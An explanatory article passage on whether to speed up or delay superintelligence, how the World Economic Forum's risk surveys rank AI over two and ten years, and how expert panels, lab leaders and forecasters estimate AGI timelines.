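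About 170,000 people die each day. If superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's population. By this rough calculation, which counts only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on how much safer one more year of work would make superintelligence.

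The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never asks whether people would consent to such a gamble. Under some assumptions, an immediate launch is the best option in Bostrom's models even with a 95% chance of catastrophe, which Häggström thinks most people would find absurd. Bostrom did warn readers of an online version of the paper that he had set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity, and that a final judgment would also have to weigh other important factors.

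Faster progress might also shorten a dangerous period. Suppose the world must pass through a stage in which some technology is already dangerous but protection against it is still poor. If the yearly risk is r and the stage lasts n years, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Yearly risk | Years in the stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 0.5% | 20 | 9.5% |
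| Twice the pace, equally careful | 0.5% | 10 | 4.9% |
| Twice the pace, with haste tripling the yearly risk | 1.5% | 10 | 14.0% |
| Faster technology, but protection arrives no sooner | 1.5% | 20 | 26.1% |

Going twice as fast reduces the total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles and safety work speeds up too, because the stage ends when protection is in place. In the last row, developers produce dangerous technology sooner but safety researchers take as long as before, so people face the higher risk for the full 20 years.

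The comparison also assumes that the next stage is safe. If that stage instead carries a yearly risk of 1%, people who finish the first stage in ten years, at a yearly risk of 0.5%, face a total risk of 14% by year 20. People who spend all 20 years in the first stage face 9.5%.

### A model of growth and existential risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes such a catastrophe more likely over the whole future.

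In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The chance of survival is e^(−X), where X is the yearly risk added up over all future years. Faster progress means less time at each level, so it reduces X if the risk eventually falls close enough to zero. If the risk never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress doesn't prevent catastrophe in this model, because even a small yearly risk makes it nearly certain if the risk continues for long enough.

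Risk can fall in the model because richer societies will pay more for safety. A society can consume at most A, its level of technology, but chooses to consume only a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than α. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. With these values, if technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves and the yearly risk also halves.

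People will make such sacrifices only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough as they grow richer. The parameter γ measures how fast that value falls, and long-run survival is possible only when γ is above 1. Risk then rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

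Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it avoids ten years of risk at slightly over 0.1% a year.

The result can reverse if safety doesn't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1+t)², where t is time. Faster technology does not improve this factor. If technology grows as (1+t)^0.5, X adds up to 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1+t)^1.5, X grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

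Risk may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If the yearly risk rises with the pace of development to the power ζ (zeta), doubling the pace multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it takes place. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace roughly doubles the total risk, as long as that risk is small. The invented case in which haste triples the yearly risk corresponds to a ζ of about 1.6. A good policy response can make acceleration safe at higher values of ζ, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to have for itself.

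In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate could still be lower than today's, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in taking the conclusion to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. The 2024 version states that it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. Much of the safety in the model comes from regulation, which growth makes people more willing to accept.

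The model's weakest assumption is that governments balance consumption against safety well. One commenter on an early draft objected, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that fear of falling behind a rival can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly doubted that real behaviour would match the ideal, according to *Summary*, an outline of his paper on existential risk. His other main objection was that the draft tied risk to consumption instead of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the 2024 model answers his criticism. It does tie risk directly to technology, but it still relies on good policy.

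*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which transformative AI raises consumption but nobody reduces the extinction risk that grows with it. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly, which is the condition that makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner would almost never choose to have the AI. The results differ because people can buy safety only in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, though wealth makes them want it in both.

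### Changing the order of inventions

If some technologies protect people and others endanger them, the order in which they arrive may matter more than the overall speed of development. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, a government could fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks while discouraging research into laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to produce material for nuclear bombs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

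The main objection is that people may be unable to tell in advance which technologies are protective. AI that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, and which group benefits more may depend on who gets it first. Research in one field also often helps others. Bostrom acknowledges that his urn has to change for the principle to make sense. The balls need textures that hint at their colour, and some need elastic bands between them, so that pulling out one drags others along.

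Competition makes the principle harder to follow, because a company or country that holds back a dangerous technology may lose its lead to one that does not. The newsletter writer Clark reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Even if governments changed the order in which technologies arrive, they would gain only time where attack remains easier than defence. Bostrom still thinks the extra time is worth having, because institutions might improve before the dangerous technology arrives.

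## What do global risk surveys say about technology over two and ten years?

In the Global Risks Perception Survey, the World Economic Forum asks people in business, universities, governments and other organisations how severe they expect a fixed list of risks to be. In each of the last three editions, respondents have ranked AI near the bottom over two years and near the top over ten. This pattern is solid evidence of opinion, but the exact ranks are much less reliable because very small differences in score can move a risk many places.

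### How the survey works

The World Economic Forum finds its respondents through its own network. For the 2026 edition of its global risks survey, it collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, after removing duplicates and responses from people who took less than two minutes or answered only the questions about themselves.

Respondents rate each of the 33 risks from 1 to 7 twice, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Anyone who completed all 66 ratings in the minimum time would have spent less than two seconds on each. Respondents can also skip questions, and only 1,105 rated any of the risks. The Forum ranks the risks by average score, from highest to lowest.

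The Forum asks for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk, which leaves unclear how to rate an improbable disaster. A respondent who sees a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might give AI a 7 because the damage would be severe, or a 2 because a catastrophe is unlikely. The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who thinks one risk could kill ten million people and another could kill everyone may give both a 7, and the two then count equally in the average.

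### AI's low and high ranks

Each cell in the table shows the two-year rank followed by the ten-year rank, with 1 the most severe. "Frontier technologies" include quantum computing, biotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces.

| Risk | 2024 edition (34 risks) | 2025 edition (33 risks) | 2026 edition (33 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29, 6 | 31, 6 | 30, 5 |
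| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 34, 24 | 33, 23 | 33, 25 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Cyber insecurity ("cyber espionage and warfare" in 2025) | 4, 8 | 5, 9 | 6, 8 |

AI's ranks have hardly changed, even though the number of experts surveyed varies between editions. The 2024 edition drew on 1,490, according to *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). The 2025 edition drew on a little over 900, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-year Horizon*. The ranks are therefore unlikely to depend much on who replied.

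In the 2026 edition, AI ranked 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list, the largest rise of any risk. Its average score was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. About half of respondents gave it a 6 or 7 over ten years, compared with 9% over two.

The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for AI's low two-year rank. Respondents may see harm from AI as fairly distant, or they may count it under other risks that are already causing harm. The second reason deserves attention because the survey's categories overlap. A deepfake of a politician is misinformation (second over two years), an attack on a bank with AI-written code is cyber insecurity (sixth), and an autonomous weapon belongs to armed conflict (fifth). Someone who worries about all three could still give "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" a low score because they had already counted the main examples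 elsewhere.

Results from the 2024 edition fit this explanation. When the World Economic Forum asked people to choose up to five risks likely to cause a global crisis that year, 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", placing it second. In the same edition, AI as a separate risk ranked 29th over two years.

In *Global Risks 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum warned against complacency about AI's low rank among risks over two years. AI had slipped from 29th to 31st, even though companies and individuals had adopted AI tools on a large scale during the year.

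In another question in the 2026 edition, respondents picked the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis that year, and AI came eighth. This result is quite different from the previous one, but the two are compatible, because a risk that a few people fear intensely and most people ignore will rank high when respondents pick one risk and low when everyone's answers are averaged. Only 4% of respondents, or about 50 people, chose AI. If half of them had picked something else, AI would probably have dropped out of the top ten.

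### How little it takes to change a rank

Scores in the lower part of the two-year list are very close together. In the 2026 edition of the World Economic Forum's survey, disruptions to critical infrastructure scored 3.69 and ranked 22nd, while AI scored 3.50 and ranked 30th. If one respondent in five had rated AI one point higher, its average would have been 3.70 and it would have ranked 22nd, ahead of infrastructure disruptions.

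Chance could explain part of such a move. A random sample of about 1,100 ratings, as spread out as AI's were, would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 points, equivalent to about four places in that part of the list. The real uncertainty is larger because the Forum's respondents are not a random sample.

A risk can rank lower over ten years than over two even though its score is higher. In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, misinformation ranked first over two years and fifth over ten. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), respondents scored all 33 risks, including misinformation, higher over ten years than over two. Misinformation fell in rank because they expected several environmental risks to worsen by more. In the 2026 edition, societal polarization also dropped, from third to ninth, while its score rose from 4.65 to 5.12.

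The distortion is the opposite for frontier technologies, whose rank understates the rise in their score. Their score had the fourth-largest increase of any risk in the 2026 edition, but they climbed only eight places from last. Biodiversity loss had the largest increase in score, although AI had the largest increase in rank.

A risk can also move up the ranking because another one falls. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth in the ten-year ranking, while misinformation rose from fifth to fourth and AI from sixth to fifth. The drop in resource shortages is enough to explain both rises, even if nobody became more worried about either risk.

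### Differences between groups

The survey covers global risks, but its respondents are mostly from Europe and North America. In the 2026 edition, 37% were from Europe, 19% from North America and under 6% from Sub-Saharan Africa. About 38% worked in business and 10% in government. Only 11% were under 30.

The groups broadly agreed on most questions. Over the next two years, younger respondents worried more about misinformation than about geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals), which ranked first overall. Over ten years, the under-30s put biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in their top ten risks. Government respondents and people in their fifties instead included the concentration of strategic resources and technologies in a few hands.

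Each of these risks ranked only tenth in its group's list, and the groups are small, with 139 people under 30 and 124 from government. Even with random sampling, groups of this size would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a point, so a risk could easily rank tenth rather than fifteenth by chance. The agreement between groups is more informative than these differences, although people in the same professional network may agree partly because they read and hear the same things.

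### What executives, employers and the public think

Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies answered the World Economic Forum's Executive Opinion Survey. Each chose five risks from a list of 34 as the biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. The Forum ranks the risks by how many people choose them.

Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam chose AI more often than any other risk, and AI was in the top five in 20 countries. In the United States it was fourth, behind economic downturn, declining health and misinformation. These rankings are much higher than 30th, although the time frame is the same.

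The method explains some of the gap. AI can enter a national top five when only a sizeable minority of executives name it, because those who leave it out do not lower an average. The subject also differs, since an executive in Germany may be thinking about AI's effect on German industry, which could be serious for the country without being a global disaster. The results do not show which harms respondents had in mind.

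Executives ranked AI outside their top five risks in 96 of the 116 economies. They mostly named familiar economic troubles, and a lack of jobs or economic opportunity came first in 27 countries. Executives in few countries showed much concern about frontier technologies, but those in Australia ranked them fourth.

The Forum cites an estimate that 86% of companies worldwide expect AI to transform their business by 2030. Someone could share that expectation and still give AI a 2 out of 7 for severity over two years, because transforming a business doesn't necessarily harm it.

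Public concern about misinformation has changed less than misinformation's rank in the Forum's surveys. In the Reuters Institute's survey of news audiences, the share of people concerned about telling true from false online was 54% in 2018 and 58% in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) and the 2024 edition show that the Forum's respondents left misinformation out of their two-year top ten in 2022 and ranked it first in 2024. These results do not conflict, because the Reuters Institute asks people whether they are concerned, while the Forum ranks each risk against the others. Anyone who saw only the Forum's ranks might therefore overestimate how much public concern has grown.

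### Twenty years of changing lists

In 2025 the World Economic Forum looked back over the twenty editions of its report, which first appeared in 2006. For each risk on the current list, it calculated the average ten-year rank and how much that rank had varied. The ranks of technological risks were among those that varied most. The Forum took this as a warning that unexpected risks are most likely to come from technology.

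The Forum also mentions a more mundane explanation, which is that most of the technological risks are fairly new to the list, so their averages cover only a few years. The category has also kept changing. In 2006 it contained nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" and the convergence of technologies. By 2025 it contained AI, frontier technologies, misinformation, censorship and surveillance, and cyber espionage and warfare.

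No entry from 2006 still appears under its old name, so it is hard to say whether the early respondents were right. Pervasive computing, meaning computers in everyday objects and places, has arrived, but the harms people now connect with it, such as surveillance and online fraud, appear under other headings. Concern about nanotechnology may have faded because the danger was exaggerated, because safety rules worked, or because people find AI more interesting to worry about.

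The rankings also depend on whether the Forum groups technologies together or lists them separately. In 2022 a single entry for "adverse tech advances" ranked eighth over ten years. By 2024 the Forum listed AI, which ranked sixth, separately from other frontier technologies, which ranked 24th.

The rankings of environmental risks have been much steadier. Extreme weather has been among the top six ten-year risks in every edition since 2014. Respondents can see floods and heatwaves getting worse, and the risk has kept the same name, whereas AI itself changes considerably between one survey and the next.

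### Do these surveys look ahead?

Critics of risk surveys say that respondents report their current worries, whatever period they are asked about. The Forum's record gives this objection a good deal of support. Inflation ranked seventh among two-year risks in the 2024 edition, soon after a worldwide surge in prices, and 29th a year later. Asset bubbles were among the top long-term risks during and just after the financial crisis, then fell sharply once the economy recovered.

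Even the ten-year ranking can change sharply between editions, although one more year of news should rarely change the outlook for a decade. Crime and illicit economic activity rose from 31st to 15th in the 2025 edition's ten-year ranking, then fell to 29th in 2026. The Forum had broadened the name of that risk, which might explain the rise but not the fall.

Respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation ninth over ten years in both 2022 and 2023, but 16th in 2024, shortly before governments began using tariffs and sanctions much more aggressively. By 2026 it ranked first over two years but 19th over ten, and it was the only one of the 33 risks that respondents expected to become less severe. They may be right that it will ease, but their earlier rankings give little reason to trust the ten-year list on timing.

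The surveys are still useful. Many respondents run companies, advise governments or set research budgets, so their worries affect what the world prepares for, whether or not they are well founded. It also helps to know if respondents underrate a danger. The World Economic Forum called its respondents "sanguine" about frontier technologies in the same edition that devoted a chapter to the risks of quantum computing. That gap between respondents and specialists is useful to anyone trying to get organisations to replace their encryption in time.

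A perception survey can also cover far more risks than a forecasting panel. The Forum's respondents rate AI, inflation, pollution and war on a single, if crude, scale. Probability forecasts for one carefully defined event are easier to check, but forecasters cannot easily compare AI with thirty other problems this way. Slow changes in opinion seem to carry some information too. Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in the ten-year ranking in 2009 to second in 2025, which is hard to dismiss as a reaction to one year's headlines.

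### AI's two-year rank and the events of 2026

The respondents who ranked AI 30th answered in August and September 2025, and their two-year ratings cover the period to 2028. So far, the events of 2026 are stronger evidence against the idea that AI risks are distant than against the low rank itself. AI systems now complete much longer tasks, testers have quickly bypassed a leading model's safeguards, and many employees of AI companies want help pacing progress.

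All of these, including weak safeguards and a worried workforce, are signs of danger, but none amounts to the damage the survey covers, which is harm to a significant share of the world's economy or population. A respondent who expected AI to advance very quickly but do limited harm by 2028 could still turn out to be right.

It may be impossible to settle the matter even in 2028. If criminals used AI to shut down a large payment system and the damage spread through several economies, the event could count on the Forum's list as an adverse outcome of AI, cyber insecurity, a disruption to critical infrastructure or an economic downturn. The respondents of 2025 would have badly underestimated the risk if it were classed as an outcome of AI, but could fairly say that they saw it coming if it were classed as cyber insecurity, which they ranked sixth.

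## How fast do experts expect AI to advance over the next decade?

Expert forecasts of how soon AI will become much more powerful vary widely. The World Economic Forum's severity ratings have no dates, but other researchers ask experts directly for years and probabilities. In spring 2026, experts on one regular panel gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. In November, a small group of forecasters wrote that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Some of this gap comes from how questions are worded, and some from real disagreement about where recent progress leads.

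### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

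These two questions are nearly equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Yet the forecast date for occupations is 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but the groups were so large that chance differences between them could hardly explain it.

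Perhaps "tasks" makes people think of problems with a right answer, while "occupations" makes them think of nurses and judges, whose work depends partly on trust. Most respondents may also have had no date in mind and made one up from whatever examples occurred to them, in which case neither 2047 nor 2116 deserves much weight. The dates are also unstable. Only a year earlier, the same question about tasks had produced a 50% date of 2060.

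Wording can have even larger effects. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. People find very small probabilities especially hard to express, so wording probably has a much smaller effect on questions about the pace of AI. The AI Impacts results show that this effect can still amount to decades.

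### How LEAP chooses and pays its forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025, partly to avoid the weaknesses of one-off surveys. To build the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues drew up lists of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers whom a government might plausibly consult (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Their sources included citation counts, leading conferences, contributors to the largest AI models and think tank staff.

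Of the about 4,000 people on the full lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Referrals and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI helped bring the total to 339 experts. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

Few people accepted the invitation, so those who did may be unusual. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight and found that the main results hardly changed. That is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the laboratory staff who expect the fastest progress are also too busy to answer surveys, giving more weight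 to the colleagues who did answer won't make up for their absence.

Each survey contains five or six questions. Experts earn about $167 per survey and spend a median of 44 minutes on it, while superforecasters earn half as much and spend a median of 90 minutes. For most questions, panelists give either a probability or three values: a low one that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute later settles each question using published data or a vote of the panel, and pays prizes for accuracy under rules that reward honest forecasts.

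The prizes should improve forecasts for 2026 or 2027 much more than forecasts for 2050, because nobody will know the 2050 results until long after the panel has ended.

### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from its eighth round of questions (Wave 8), held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100 and the year they expected it if it did. The median forecasts were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters.

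The 2050 date for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which a headline like "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits. The median expert sees a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so the overall chance of AGI by a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
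| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The row for 2057 is based on the assumption that the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The experts' forecast puts the chance of AGI below 50% by 2050 and at 50% around 2057. It implies a chance somewhat below 20% for the decade to 2036.

Even this calculation is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 20%. If it does come this century, they put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 10%, 60% and 25%, respectively. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 10%, 48% and 5%, so the true median is 10%. We would need the individual answers to know how far the real figure is from 20%.

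To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that wrote excellent software but handled negotiations badly would not qualify. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement instead requires AI to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard of performance, but AI would not have to meet it in every occupation. Panelists presumably used the definition in the main text, which is much more detailed.

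The question also resolves by vote, with AGI deemed to have arrived when more than half of LEAP panelists agree that it exists. Forecasters must therefore also guess how quickly experts will recognise it. Experts already disagree about what today's systems can do, so a majority could take years to agree after some of them think AGI has arrived.

### How the panel has changed its mind

In Wave 8, panelists again rated how important AI will have been by 2040, as they had in the panel's first survey in summer 2025. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch").

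Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Experts now give AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, including an 11% chance of reaching level 10.

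The comparison follows the same people, so a change in membership cannot explain the rise. The rise was small given how much AI improved in those nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are easier to check and rather odd. When the survey opened, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's old estimate of the trend. But the median expert did not expect 8 hours until 2030. That is only slightly more than one further doubling, so the experts expected a doubling to take about seven months in 2026 but three to four years afterwards.

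The simplest explanation is that many experts followed the trend for the near future and were generally cautious about anything later. Some may have expected progress to hit an obstacle, or METR to run out of suitable tasks, and the medians for the two questions may also come from different people. Superforecasters' median date for 8 hours was 2028, which is closer to the trend, while the public's was 2037, which is much further from it. Before the survey closed, METR added to its results a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that experts expected for 2026 had happened by early May.

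### What experts expected of AI research

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development, because some experts think AI that improves AI will cause an explosion in capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, judging by the specific forecasts, the median expert did not expect such an explosion soon.

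Panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than forecast. The section had only 15 problems, so each one solved adds almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the earlier leaders had each solved one problem and together had solved three. The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of rapid progress than the percentages suggest.

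Forecasts of the industry's size were also moderate. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That growth of about 17% a year is within the International Energy Agency's projected range. Experts expected top AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, about 40% more than in late 2025. In a bolder forecast, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time staff would each report a value of $10 billion or more.

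None of these figures rules out a feedback loop. If a laboratory could make far better use of its existing chips, capabilities would grow much faster than data centres. But experts who thought such a loop was imminent would probably have given higher numbers for programming, the skill it depends on most.

### How much the experts disagree

A median forecast doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues separated the two by treating each expert's answer as a probability distribution and averaging the distributions. The variance of this pooled distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. Across the first three waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of this variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

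For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and the experts' individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. Even if all the experts had the same central forecast, the standard deviation would still be about 16 points, because most of them are far from sure of their own forecasts.

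For the same question, each expert's own uncertainty explained 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. Disagreement between experts accounts for a larger share in later years, probably because small differences in the growth rates they assume have more time to compound.

Profession explains very little of the disagreement, although people often suppose that economists doubt AI progress and AI company staff are enthusiasts. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports that only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of its four expert groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Experts disagree mostly within professions. On new medicines, for instance, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for at least half of US sales of newly approved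 drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected 10% or less.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The best-known result from LEAP's early surveys was first reported incorrectly. In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

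The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had posted its announcement, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

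An expert's forecast of the vote can differ widely from her own probability of rapid progress. An expert who sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress might think that 90% of panelists would recognise it if it came, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Her best forecast of the vote would then be 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22.5%, more than twice her own probability. Another expert might have ignored the odd wording and entered her own probability of 23%. The two answers look the same, so nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from the results. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

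The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the paper and *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the first release still have the old wording.

The design had a sensible reason behind it, since people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, and a panel vote gives a definite result for deciding the prizes. As one critic suggested, the institute could also have asked panelists for their own probabilities. Those answers would have been impossible to score but much more informative.

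Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves, and this problem is harder to fix. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected less still had to divide 100% among the three scenarios. One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

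Events since then have given both sides some support. On METR's self-contained tasks, AI passed the software part of the slow scenario years ahead of its 2030 date. Robots may be behind schedule. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. A single label such as "slow" therefore doesn't describe progress in both areas.

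In later waves, the institute has asked panelists about harms and benefits under scenarios of this kind, with either slow or rapid progress. This avoids the confusion over votes, because panelists only have to suppose that a scenario happens.

### Forecasts from the laboratories

The people who run AI companies expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious: in August 2025 he expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly nearer five.

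AI company leaders see unreleased models, so they may know things that outside experts don't, but they also raise money on the promise of rapid progress. In an online discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one commenter argued that these incentives make their statements weak evidence. That is a reasonable starting point, but their record so far is fairly good. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

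### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, often updates its forecast dates and explains why. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the authors' most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note to explain this after many readers took 2027 as the group's central forecast. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

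The group's medians first moved later, then earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By April it was mid-2028, because he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

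With ten doublings to go, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months. Reducing the required horizon by a factor of three saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the faster rate. That reduction was based on a judgment about how impressive one model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to be, so the forecast is less exact than its dates suggest.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were openly unhappy with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today, they would work 2 times as fast after one doubling, and 3, 5 and 9 times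 as fast after the next three. Uplift is closer to what matters for AI research, but it is hard to measure, and the forecast still depends on how much uplift an automated coder would require.

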